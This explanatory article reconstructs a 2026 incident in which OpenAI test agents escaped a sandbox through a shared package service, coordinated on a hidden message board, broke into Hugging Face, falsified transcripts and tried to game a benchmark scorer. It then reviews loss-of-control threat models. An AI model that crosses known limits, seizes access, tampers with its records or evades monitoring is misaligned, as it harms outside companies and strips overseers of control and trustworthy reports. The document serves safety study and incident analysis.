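# What the 2026 OpenAI–Hugging Face agent incident shows about AI loss of control

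## What happened when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill got out of their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets. The incident lasted from 8 to 13 July. Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI didn't work out until 20 July that its own models had done it. OpenAI's technical report called this the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation. People still dispute whether it was also a case of loss of control, where AI systems act against their operators' wishes and people cannot readily stop or correct them.

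### The test

An agent here is an AI model running in a loop with tools such as a command line and a browser, so it can take many steps without a person directing each one. A sandbox is an isolated computer environment meant to keep an agent away from other systems and the internet. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that developers use to measure what a model can do, and an automated scorer decides whether an agent has passed each task. Current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act. An agent's transcript consists of its chain of thought and the log of its actions. Investigators later read more than a thousand transcripts to learn what the agents had been trying to do.

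The benchmark, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a software weakness into a working attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest outside description of the tasks. METR, which evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research. Each agent must retrieve a "flag", a piece of arbitrary data that proves it got in, from a target program on a separate server. The instructions restrict the agent to one particular vulnerability and state that it will fail if it gets in any other way.

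ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets cannot be broken into by the intended route. It is hard to tell in advance whether a vulnerability can be exploited at all. OpenAI checked its own results after the incident and found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. ExploitGym's makers had no part in the July tests, which OpenAI ran on its own infrastructure.

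Customers normally use OpenAI's models behind classifiers, automated filters that stop a model from pursuing high-risk hacking work. OpenAI switched these filters off for the tests because it wanted to find out the most a model could do and decide which safeguards the model would need before release. With the filters on, the tests would partly have measured the filters. In its first statement, quoted by the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), OpenAI said the purpose was to prompt "models to pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths".

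That left the sandbox to contain the agents. It gave them no direct internet connection, but they could install software packages from a service they all shared inside OpenAI's research network. This service, a copy of a commercial product named Artifactory, could fetch material from outside.

### From 7 to 13 July

Agents in earlier runs had been leaving notes for one another in the package service since May, and at the start of July they overloaded it. OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July, replaced it with a rebuilt copy and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

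According to METR, the ExploitGym runs that followed launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which should have worked alone. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents reached the public bug tracker of an open-source project. This is the first internet contact after the rebuild that OpenAI has confirmed. The agents got out through the package service, which they found they could use as a relay. By that evening, agents in separate sandboxes were also writing to one another on an unsanctioned message board inside the package service.

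On 9 July, two agents independently gained full control of the virtual machine containing their sandbox, and one of them then got past OpenAI's outbound network controls. Other agents took over a server outside OpenAI that a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs had left open to the internet, and used it as a base for much of what followed.

The next morning, at 09:41 UTC on 10 July, an agent came across 14 working Hugging Face credentials that users had left in a public dataset on the platform. The agent confirmed that the accounts had write permission and posted the credentials on the message board for others to use. So far, the agents had not broken into anything at Hugging Face.

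The agents broke in on Saturday 11 July. Shortly after 04:30, a dataset that an agent had built for the purpose made a Hugging Face production server reveal internal settings, including secrets. Within half an hour, live production credentials were on the message board. METR found that hundreds of agents then dropped other work to try to get further in. At 16:07, one of them ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server for the first time. From there, the agents gained administrator-level access across several of the company's clusters (groups of machines managed as one) in under 13 hours.

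The two companies' accounts of this part of the intrusion agree in outline but differ in some details. The IT firm noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a close summary of Hugging Face's own reconstruction, places the decisive moment at 22:43 on 11 July, when a single stolen credential opened several clusters at once because of an old configuration mistake. OpenAI puts the corresponding step at around midnight. It also describes narrower access, equivalent to an administrator's in one cluster and sufficient to create a privileged process in another.

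Many of the agents' runs stopped at about the same time early on 12 July, and METR does not know why. Those still running spent the day collecting more credentials and copying private benchmark files. That night they got onto Hugging Face's internal network through its VPN, the gateway meant for staff, and just before one in the morning on 13 July they downloaded source code. Hugging Face's security team cut their access later that day, and the last action in its records was at 14:14 UTC.

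Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions from these days. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's summary, which dates the first action to 02:28 UTC on 9 July, two days before anything happened on Hugging Face's own servers. The count therefore includes the escape and the preparations on outside machines. noze's breakdown puts 7,677 of the actions, or 44%, on 11 July alone, compared with 1,135 the day before, when the agents were mostly looking around. Most of the actions failed, as Fortune (2026) reported from the same timeline, and the agents got in through the small number that succeeded.

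### Two models, about 700 attackers

METR attributes about 95% of the agents to an unreleased OpenAI research model, which it calls HPIM ("highly-persistent internal model"), and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. METR could not rule out that another model accounted for a small part of the activity.

The internal research model is similar in size to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained it for persistence and for working with other agents, among other things, and only a few of its staff used the model, for research. The company says it never intended to release it. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not built the model to misbehave for an experiment or trained it simply to comply with any request.

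The research model did nearly everything of consequence at Hugging Face. It obtained the credentials, made the first malicious dataset, took control of whole machines and got into the company's private network. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. One of its agents reused a break-in method that another agent had worked out, ran code on a different production server and then met refusals when it tried to go further. Another copied a few rows of a private dataset into a public one. A third used a credential from the message board to read ten protected rows of a dataset for evaluating models. GPT-5.6 Sol was already available to the public, but these agents ran it in a configuration that the public did not have, without classifiers and with reduced safeguards.

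METR estimates that roughly 1,200 agents took part in the message board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face. Both groups were small fractions of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched.

### The damage

OpenAI says the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, which process the datasets users upload, and gained root access, or full control, on at least one production machine. It says they also downloaded four private code repositories, took "limited internal data", and collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, VPN, code storage and staff messaging system, along with dozens of keys to other companies' services.

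The only customer content the agents opened, according to the Hugging Face summary that Schneier quotes, was five datasets whose names and files pointed to ExploitGym or to CyberGym, a closely related security benchmark. One of the files was a private 731-megabyte CyberGym archive. The only customer records they read were technical data about search queries. This selectiveness fits both companies' conclusion that the attack was meant to get a passing score on the test, although investigators disagree about what exactly the agents hoped to find.

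Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models, datasets or Spaces (small applications that users host there), and the software it distributes was checked and found clean. According to noze's summary, the agents read an internal database but did not write to it. OpenAI reports no effect on its products or its customers' data.

These assurances are narrower than they may sound. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach (2026) points out that the agents may have been able to change software even if no unauthorised software shipped. They were able to. On 13 July they altered a private Hugging Face repository and opened a draft request to merge the change, which triggered the company's automated build system. The request was closed and the altered branch deleted before anything reached production. Dubach adds that finding no bulk extraction in the logs does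 not show that no data left the company's systems, and four repositories did.

Hugging Face had to rebuild the compromised machines and replace the stolen credentials. Cross (2026) reports in *AI Agents Infiltrated Hugging Face Months Before Hack*, an article for the small outlet Auton AI News, that the company rebuilt roughly a third of its systems. OpenAI's report does not include this figure, which is best treated as unconfirmed.

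### Modal Labs and the other outside accounts

The agents used an intermediate server between their sandboxes and Hugging Face. A customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing provider, was running a CyberGym application there, a public service that executes code for security tests. The application was exposed to the internet without proper protection. On 9 July, agents broke into it and gained full control inside the customer's container, the isolated part of a machine where the customer's software ran. They used the container to launch commands, store material and relay traffic. After intervening, Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' own logs from this server and based much of its timeline on them.

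The agents got into one customer's workload on Modal's platform but went no further. In *OpenAI's rogue agent breached a second company, executive confirms*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that, according to Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, a customer had left an endpoint exposed and the platform "was not compromised in any way". OpenAI's own investigation reached the same conclusion. The headline's "second company" is therefore accurate only if it refers to the customer, whom neither Modal nor OpenAI had named. Stanciuc's article also wrongly says that the agents reached Modal after Hugging Face. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026), published a day later, gives the correct order.

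The agents compromised at least one more account, which belonged to a user of a software storage service that OpenAI calls only "Organization 1". On 9 July they found the user's credentials in a public archive of leaked text, and until 13 July they used the account to store stolen credentials and files they needed for their attacks. OpenAI found no evidence of other harm to the service. The agents also queried various other companies' services with credentials that were already public. In late July, TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI agent did more than hack Hugging Face* (2026) put the number of services with compromised accounts at four. OpenAI's later report describes only the Modal customer and Organization 1 in any detail.

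### How the story came out

Hugging Face was the first to disclose the incident. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, described an intrusion "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The company did not know whose system it was. It suspected that the attacker had either tricked a commercial model into dropping its restrictions or used an openly available model that had none, and it reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

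The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attackers had reached any OpenAI data. On 19 July an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged odd activity in the company's research network, where agents had kept breaking into OpenAI's systems after Hugging Face shut them out. While cleaning up, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because its attacker had stolen them. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this exchange, on 20 July, was when OpenAI realised the two companies were dealing with the same incident. OpenAI said so publicly on 21 July.

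Hugging Face published more detail on 27 July in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), which describes the attack step by step from the victim's side. In a talk on 5 August at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas, OpenAI disclosed the notes that agents had been leaving in the package service since May and the later attacks on its own infrastructure. Two long reports came out on 26 August, one by OpenAI and one by METR with Redwood Research. OpenAI's report drew on the investigators' findings, but METR had not seen OpenAI's text before publication and did not set out to check it.

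Much of the press coverage predates these reports, and some of its mistakes are still repeated. The most common is to attribute the break-in to a single agent, when about 700 agents took part, working in separate sandboxes. Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* described one agent that "ran amok", and Hugging Face itself referred to "the agent" in its July timeline. Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026) reported two agents, evidently because it mistook the two models for two individual agents. It also said that one of them was inside Hugging Face for two and a half days before carrying out the 17,600 actions, but those actions make up the whole campaign, including the preparations.

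Other accounts overstate how many agents took part. Cross attributes the attack to 1,200 agents, but that is METR's count of all the agents on the message board. breached.company, a site that covers security breaches, withdrew its early account after the August reports and told readers that the incident had involved more than one agent and lasted longer than a weekend. The agents moved through Hugging Face's systems over the weekend of 11 and 12 July, but they had been on the internet since the Wednesday before.

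In September, an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found traces of OpenAI agents on Hugging Face from as early as 13 May, including two compromised user accounts. Cross describes this as two months of probing before the attack. OpenAI's August report had already mentioned agents using exposed Hugging Face credentials on 13 and 26 May, in one case to look for a protein file missing from a training task. Wiedermann-Moeller's evidence suggests the agents did more than that. Neither OpenAI nor the researchers have found anything directly connecting the May activity to the July break-in.

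## How do we know what the agents did, and how reliable is the record?

Almost everything the public knows about the incident comes from three accounts: one by Hugging Face, one by OpenAI, and one by METR with Redwood Research. Each is based on different evidence.

Hugging Face could reconstruct what the agents did from its own server logs and those it recovered from the agents' intermediate server. The logs did not contain the agents' instructions or reasoning, so the company's explanation of the motive is a guess. In the summary that Schneier quotes, it introduces that explanation with "As far as we were able to infer". Hugging Face used AI agents to read the logs. The commercial models it tried first refused because the logs were full of real attack commands, so it switched to GLM-5.2, an openly available model it could run on its own machines.

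OpenAI had the widest view of the incident because it held the prompts, transcripts, network records and training history. Its technical report covers May to July. But OpenAI was investigating itself, and CrowdStrike, the security firm it hired to validate key findings, was assisting its outside lawyers. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report omits the prompt its researchers gave the agents and contains no code, whereas Hugging Face published code and evidence from its systems. OpenAI's blog post from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), includes some of the agents' messages and reasoning.

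METR and Redwood could read the agents' reasoning at length, but only in material that OpenAI gave them, so the evidence about what the agents were thinking comes from OpenAI's records alone. For technical details of the break-in, METR relied on timelines from both OpenAI and Hugging Face.

Where the accounts overlap, they mostly agree. METR's transcripts show the agents losing access to Hugging Face on 13 July, the day Hugging Face says it cut them off. But some numbers differ. METR writes that the agent searching for credentials on 10 July found two that worked, while OpenAI counts 14. More importantly, the explanation of the agents' motive changed. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) told the public that the agents were after the test solutions, but METR later concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked.

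### Was it a marketing stunt?

Some people doubted the whole story. In Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, the journalist Casey Newton quotes a Bluesky user who called it "basically a marketing pitch for their models". Newton, whose fiancé works at OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, calls this ridiculous. He writes that OpenAI lost control of its models, that they hacked one of its partners, and that the company didn't notice for several days.

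The order of events is strong evidence that the incident wasn't a publicity stunt. Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own monitoring, reported it to law enforcement and disclosed it on 16 July, five days before OpenAI admitted any part in it. The press also covered the break-in before OpenAI's admission, including Axios in *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). To stage a stunt, Hugging Face would have had to publicise its own security failure and mislead the authorities to promote a company it hadn't named. The 16 July disclosure is better evidence on this point than Hugging Face's longer timeline, because OpenAI later contributed to the timeline.

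Other evidence supports this account. OpenAI says that when the two companies compared notes on 20 July, Hugging Face reported that it had found the address of OpenAI's package service during its own investigation. Willison (2026) points out that JFrog, which makes the software behind that service, released an update whose notes credit OpenAI with finding eight security flaws. The agents may not have used all eight to escape, because OpenAI also sent JFrog flaws that its models found during the later review.

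Newton also considers a weaker version of the claim, that OpenAI might benefit from presenting a security failure as proof of how capable its models are. OpenAI's first statement lends this some support, since it mentioned "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and encouraged security teams to apply for access to its models. Newton doubts that any such benefit outweighs the risk of a model that can't be controlled. The incident also disrupted OpenAI's own work. The company shut down the research model and said in late August that its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) was still on hold. The promotional language is a reason to be wary of how OpenAI describes the incident, but the evidence that it happened doesn't depend on OpenAI's statements.

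### How METR and Redwood investigated

The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR. They agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July and worked at its offices for six days over three visits, ending on 16 August. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it values at about $400,000.

The two sides agreed on seven questions:

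- Which models were involved, and what were they for?
- What instructions did the agents receive?
- What did the agents do, and in what order?
- How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
- Did they take active steps to conceal what they were doing?
- Did separate agents collaborate, and how?
- Did the nature of ExploitGym contribute to the misbehaviour?

OpenAI asked for the question about ExploitGym. The others closely follow a list that METR had already published.

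The evidence improved a great deal between visits. The investigators started with about 80 transcripts and soon had about 285, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check how complete this set was, they took random messages from the message board and looked in the set for the agents that had written them. Most of the agents that had posted about the attack were missing. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler rule, meant to include every ExploitGym agent that had used the main message board between 7 and 13 July.

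The final collection had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files. This time the investigators traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them, and six more only to the agent that wrote them. They estimate they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Some transcripts break off early, and sandbox resets erased parts of others.

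The investigators did not discover until the third visit, when they had more data, that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. The extra data also let them piece together the history of the agents' large joint projects for the first time.

The transcripts were far too long for the three investigators to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. These agents searched the transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or helping other agents, and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators checked selected passages themselves.

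### Which findings are weakest?

METR says this help was unreliable. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository under a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have made it sound too worrying, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change. METR didn't catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying in its analysis but is not confident that it would have noticed any lies.

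These problems weaken METR's negative findings most. In the cases METR saw, agents discussed tampering with their transcripts only as a way to fool the scorer, not people. But that finding relies on searches by a model that missed the falsified transcripts when it first searched for deception. The investigators also had little time to read the results of the final search for agents evading security monitoring, so their examples of this come from the earlier 285 transcripts. They acknowledge that they may have missed rare but much clearer cases of deception.

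The agents also tampered with the record itself. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain commands or outputs that an agent had falsified. All the examples METR found were small, obvious tests. More extensive falsification could have gone undetected, but METR argues that it would then expect to see some moderately ambitious attempts, and it found none. The copy of the message board dates from 20 July, by which time agents had administrator access to the system running it. METR thinks it unlikely that they altered the messages in any way that matters but can't rule it out.

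METR's counts depend on how strict its criteria were. A strict search found that at least 20% of the agents were interested in tampering with their transcripts, while looser searches found around 50%. The estimate of 700 attackers includes agents that did preparatory work, such as looking for exposed Hugging Face credentials, so it doesn't mean that 700 agents got into the company's servers. METR also warns that its analysis agents may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the group was.

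The order of events is more certain. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see the time. When they tested this method on known times, the typical error was 12 seconds, but estimates could still be off by hours in stretches where agents rarely saw the time.

### What was out of scope

OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July. That excluded the notes agents left in May and the takeover of one of OpenAI's own research clusters on 19 July. Even within that period, the investigators saw only one transcript from before 6 July and relied on OpenAI's assurance that they weren't missing any critical steps.

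Three large questions were also left out:

- Was the behaviour part of a broader pattern of similar incidents?
- Would the agents have done something more harmful in other circumstances?
- How did the behaviour arise in training, and how could it be fixed?

METR had raised all three in a July post on how to investigate what AI models tend to do after an incident. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted AI companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and have independent researchers lead, or at least review, investigations of the worst ones. It expected a full investigation to take weeks or months. OpenAI gave METR much less access than METR had called for.

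| What METR called for in July | What it got from OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Ability to run all the models involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal research model |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, with a bit over 90% of the activity on the main message board |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, as training was out of scope |
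| Experiments that remove parts of the training data | None, as training was out of scope |

METR didn't have the research model, so it couldn't test whether the model would behave the same way or worse in new situations. The only information about the model's training comes from OpenAI, which reports that attempts to probe off-limits systems and unauthorised messages between agents both became more common during a training run that contributed to the model. Several researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May, but METR did not investigate this.

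METR also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or the company's own investigation and planned fixes.

### Was the investigation independent?

OpenAI called METR's work an independent investigation, but critics, including the AI policy analyst Peter Wildeford, argued that the terms ruled that out. OpenAI chose the dates, supplied the data and could remove any non-public information apart from the general scope and terms of the work. It cut some details of how the research model was trained and used, and allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, down from more than a hundred in METR's private report. METR also changed the structure, emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI.

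One critic blamed OpenAI alone, for imposing restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The critic wanted outside investigators to have the kind of access and editorial freedom that the US National Transportation Safety Board has in accident investigations. If companies won't grant this voluntarily, the critic argued, lawmakers should consider requiring it after sufficiently serious incidents.

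METR defends the arrangement as an "excellent precedent". OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, gave them more data when they asked, and let them state at the top of the report whether it had made any undisclosed redactions that were important to their conclusions. They state that it had not. But METR also concedes that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its substantive claims.

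The published report contradicts OpenAI's first account of the motive and describes how agents falsified their own records, so it is not a whitewash. The restrictions on scope limited what the public could learn more than the redactions did, because even with full editorial freedom, METR could not have answered questions about training without access to the training data.

Outside evaluators also depend on what a company's staff are willing to tell them. METR found many of OpenAI's researchers forthcoming, but it couldn't check everything they said. One pointed out that OpenAI had trained its agents to work together on some tasks, which may be why the agents took on assignments from the message board. Investigating that was outside METR's scope. Researchers also described OpenAI's own searches of the transcripts for severe deception, which were unfinished and had found nothing notable so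 far.

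## What do loss-of-control threat models claim, and what would count as evidence for them?

A threat model is a step-by-step account of how a harm could happen. Security engineers use them to work out how an attacker might get into a system, and AI researchers use them to work out how people might lose control of an AI. Because the steps are separate, people can check which ones the agents took in July 2026.

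### What counts as loss of control?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reserves the term "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control" and people could regain control only at enormous cost or not at all. It separately treats cases where an agent merely does something its developer didn't want as reliability problems. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts this narrow definition to reserve a different kind of emergency response for catastrophes.

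Bengio also co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which uses a broader definition. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the press release for the panel's brief on the incident, applies "loss of control" whenever people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an AI system that acts on its own. This can include a failure that people later correct.

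Whether the incident counts as loss of control depends on the definition. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and OpenAI later shut down the research model, so people did regain control, with far smaller losses than the safety report's definition describes. The case is more debatable under the UN panel's definition. OpenAI failed to stop its agents for days, but it hadn't noticed what they were doing, which leaves open whether it could have stopped them sooner.

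Some writers use "loss of control" more loosely. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, a web page from a careers advice organisation, calls the incident the first known case of a company losing control of its AIs so badly that they did what would be a serious felony for a human. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* grades loss of control in levels. At level 5, corrective measures no longer work and there is harm at scale.

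*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also separates active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human control in pursuit of their own goals, from passive loss of control, in which people give up control, for instance by letting AI gradually gain economic and political influence. An intrusion by agents is relevant only to the active kind.

The safety report lists three conditions for active loss of control: AI systems have capabilities that could undermine human control, they tend to use those capabilities that way, and people deploy them where they have the access and opportunity to do harm. In the UN press release, Bengio lists a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it, and says that in 2026 "all three came together in a real system". His conditions are easier to meet because a misaligned goal can be as modest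 as passing a test by forbidden means, whereas the safety report requires a tendency to use dangerous capabilities in ways that lead to loss of control. The panel claims less than Bengio does. The web page for its brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, presents the incident as a warning about "one possible route" and doesn't estimate how likely that route is.

The safety report, published in February 2026, described agents as unable to sustain long autonomous operations or adapt reliably to unexpected obstacles. In the incident five months later, a group of agents kept up an attack for days, so this part of the report's assessment of capabilities is out of date.

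### Five accounts of how it could happen

The most mundane account starts with reward hacking, getting a high score by a route the designers did not intend. Developers train models by rewarding whatever scores well, and the score is an imperfect stand-in for what they want. The safety report describes an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, without improving the answers. It also cites early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to find and exploit flaws in the scoring.

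Ajeya Cotra, later one of the outside investigators of the July incident, extended this argument to AI takeover in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022). She argues that a model trained to do whatever earns reward will cheat in small ways while it is weak. As it becomes more capable, it can deceive the people who check its work and eventually seize control of the scoring process so that nobody can lower its score. It could do all this without any hostility towards people. Seizing control is the most disputed step, because developers may catch and correct the cheating long before then, and a model that cheats on tests may not pursue goals beyond them.

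Scheming means covertly pursuing a goal of one's own while misleading the people in charge. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined models that behave well in training because they expect this to bring them power later. Such a model would have to understand that it is in training, care about something beyond its current task, and conclude that behaving well serves that goal. Carlsmith is concerned because many different long-term goals would give a model this same motive, so good behaviour in tests couldn't rule scheming out. The main counterargument is that training may never produce such goals, since a model that cares only about its current score would do just as well. Reward hackers can also lie, so to distinguish them from schemers, investigators need to know whom a model is deceiving and what it wants once the task is over.

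Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different goals give an agent reason to seek the same things along the way. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued for it in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) using the example of a robot whose only purpose is to play chess. He argued that, without special precautions, the robot would resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and gather resources, because doing so would help it play chess. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and listed the sub-goals he expected, including survival, keeping one's goals unchanged and acquiring resources. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), by Carlsmith, applies the argument to capable systems that make plans and understand what power would let them do. It breaks the path to catastrophe into premises that readers can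 assess one at a time.

The argument establishes that access and survival would be useful for most goals, but not that a trained model will pursue them. A model whose only goal is to finish today's task, for example, has little use for long-term survival. An agent stealing a password to pass a test is weak evidence for the idea. Agents gathering resources their task had no use for, or protecting themselves from shutdown, would be much stronger evidence.

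Autonomous replication means an AI system copying itself to new computers and keeping itself running without human help. METR set out the steps in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024). Someone steals or openly releases a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, or the model copies them out itself. Copies of the model then earn or steal money, pay for computers to run more copies, and spread so widely that the authorities can't find and shut down all of them. According to the February safety report, models could not yet reliably complete key steps, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers.

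In a rogue deployment, agents run where a company can't monitor them or shut them down. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research described the idea in *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* (2024). Without leaving the company's computers, the agents could gain administrator access to the systems that run its models, start unmonitored copies of themselves, and use its chips for work nobody approved. They could then steal model weights or sabotage safety research.

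These accounts overlap. Instrumental convergence explains why agents might try to escape control, while replication and rogue deployment describe where they end up. A scheming model might attempt either. A person could also cause a loss of control by directing an AI system to undermine it, as the safety report points out.

### The links they share

Much of what these accounts predict comes down to seven links that people can check against an incident.

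| Link | What would establish it | What could be mistaken for it |
|---|---|---|
| Pursuing an unintended goal | Reasoning or actions aimed at something the instructions ruled out or never asked for | A harmful result of following instructions |
| Crossing a known boundary | An agent acknowledges a limit and then passes it | An agent passes a limit nobody told it about |
| Gaining access or resources | Agents obtain working credentials, machines or money beyond what their task supplied | Failed attempts to get them |
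| Coordinating | Agents divide up work or act on one another's messages | Many copies do the same thing separately |
| Evading detection | Agents take steps to keep people from noticing | Nobody happens to be looking |
| Persisting after shutdown | Agents keep running, or restart, after someone tries to end their runs | Runs continue because nobody tries to end them |
| Becoming impossible to stop | Competent, determined attempts to stop the agents fail | People respond slowly |

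The links don't have to occur in this order, and no account needs all of them. Reward hacking can do serious damage even if every agent stops when its operator ends the run. The case for scheming depends mostly on the agents' goals and whether they deceive people. Replication and rogue deployment both require agents that keep running against their operators' wishes. Under the safety report's definition, loss of control occurs only if the agents are impossible or extremely costly to stop. The *Singapore Consensus* similarly says that evidence that AI systems have particular abilities to undermine control isn't evidence that they can bring about a full loss of control.

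Writing after the incident, Ozer, Erenay and Berber (2026) similarly divide it into reward hacking, escape from containment, usable access, persistence and a failure of detection in *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure*. In their simulation, an outside organisation suffers an incident only if all five happen, so the probabilities multiply. If each stage had a 50% chance once the earlier ones had happened (an invented figure), the chance of all five would be about 3%.

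Ozer and colleagues ran the simulation 100,000 times for each of four sets of safeguards. Incidents occurred in 2.5% of runs with weak safeguards, 1.9% with stronger network isolation alone, 1.1% with stronger monitoring alone and 0.3% with every safeguard strengthened. They chose the inputs by judgement, so these percentages are not forecasts. When they varied the model's coefficients by up to 25% in 300 reruns, the full set of safeguards always had the fewest incidents and weak safeguards always had the most. But the simulated chain of events ends with an undetected intrusion and has no stage in which people are unable to stop the agents.

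*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) expresses the chance of a "scope escape" as the chance that an agent tries something outside its permitted scope, multiplied by the chance that its environment lets the attempt succeed. In one study that Bouke cites, a model attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and carried them out in 41%. Better barriers could have reduced the 41% to zero without changing how often the model tried. Bouke cautions that the two chances aren't fully separable, because what an agent tries depends partly on what its environment offers.

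Results alone can also make an agent look worse than it was. According to Bouke, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort a task, but a misconfiguration made the command fail, and the model then tried seven more times to give up. Anyone looking only at the outcome would group it with agents that never tried to stop.

The distinction between attempt and success helps with a dispute over the UN brief. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the panel treats the incident primarily as a failure of model alignment instead of corporate oversight. They have a point about emphasis, although the panel's press release does call the neglect of basic cybersecurity the "immediate lesson". The two explanations are compatible, because poor isolation explains why the agents' attempts to get out succeeded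 but not why the agents made them.

### When does an event favour one explanation over another?

An event is evidence for one explanation over another if it is likelier under the first than under the second. Statisticians call the ratio between the two probabilities the likelihood ratio, and use it to update the odds:

odds after the event = odds before the event × likelihood ratio

Suppose someone initially thinks reward hacking and scheming are equally likely explanations of what the agents did, so the odds are 1 to 1. (All numbers in this example are invented.) Then they learn that the agents broke into another company. If the break-in had a 30% chance of happening under either explanation, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 1, however alarming the break-in was.

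Next, they learn that the agents' written reasoning was openly aimed at fooling the scorer. They might give this a probability of 0.8 under reward hacking, because a reward hacker wants the score. They might give it only 0.2 under scheming, because a schemer has bigger aims and a reason to hide its plans. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, so the odds move to 4 to 1 in favour of reward hacking, a probability of 80%.

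Two people can read the same transcripts and still disagree. A reader who began at 4 to 1 in favour of scheming would end up at even odds. Another might expect a clever schemer to write about the scorer as a cover story, and so put the second probability at 0.6. The ratio then falls to about 1.3, which makes the reasoning only weak evidence against scheming.

In this example, the break-in doesn't help distinguish reward hacking from scheming, but it can still count against a third hypothesis, that the agents reliably respect limits they know about. If a break-in had a 1% chance under that hypothesis and a 30% chance under either reward hacking or scheming, it would count 30 to 1 against the third hypothesis.

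About 95% of the agents ran on the same model, and many of them read the same message board, so the roughly 1,300 transcripts are not independent pieces of evidence. Ten independent observations, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, would move even odds to more than a million to 1, but ten similar transcripts may provide little more evidence than one.

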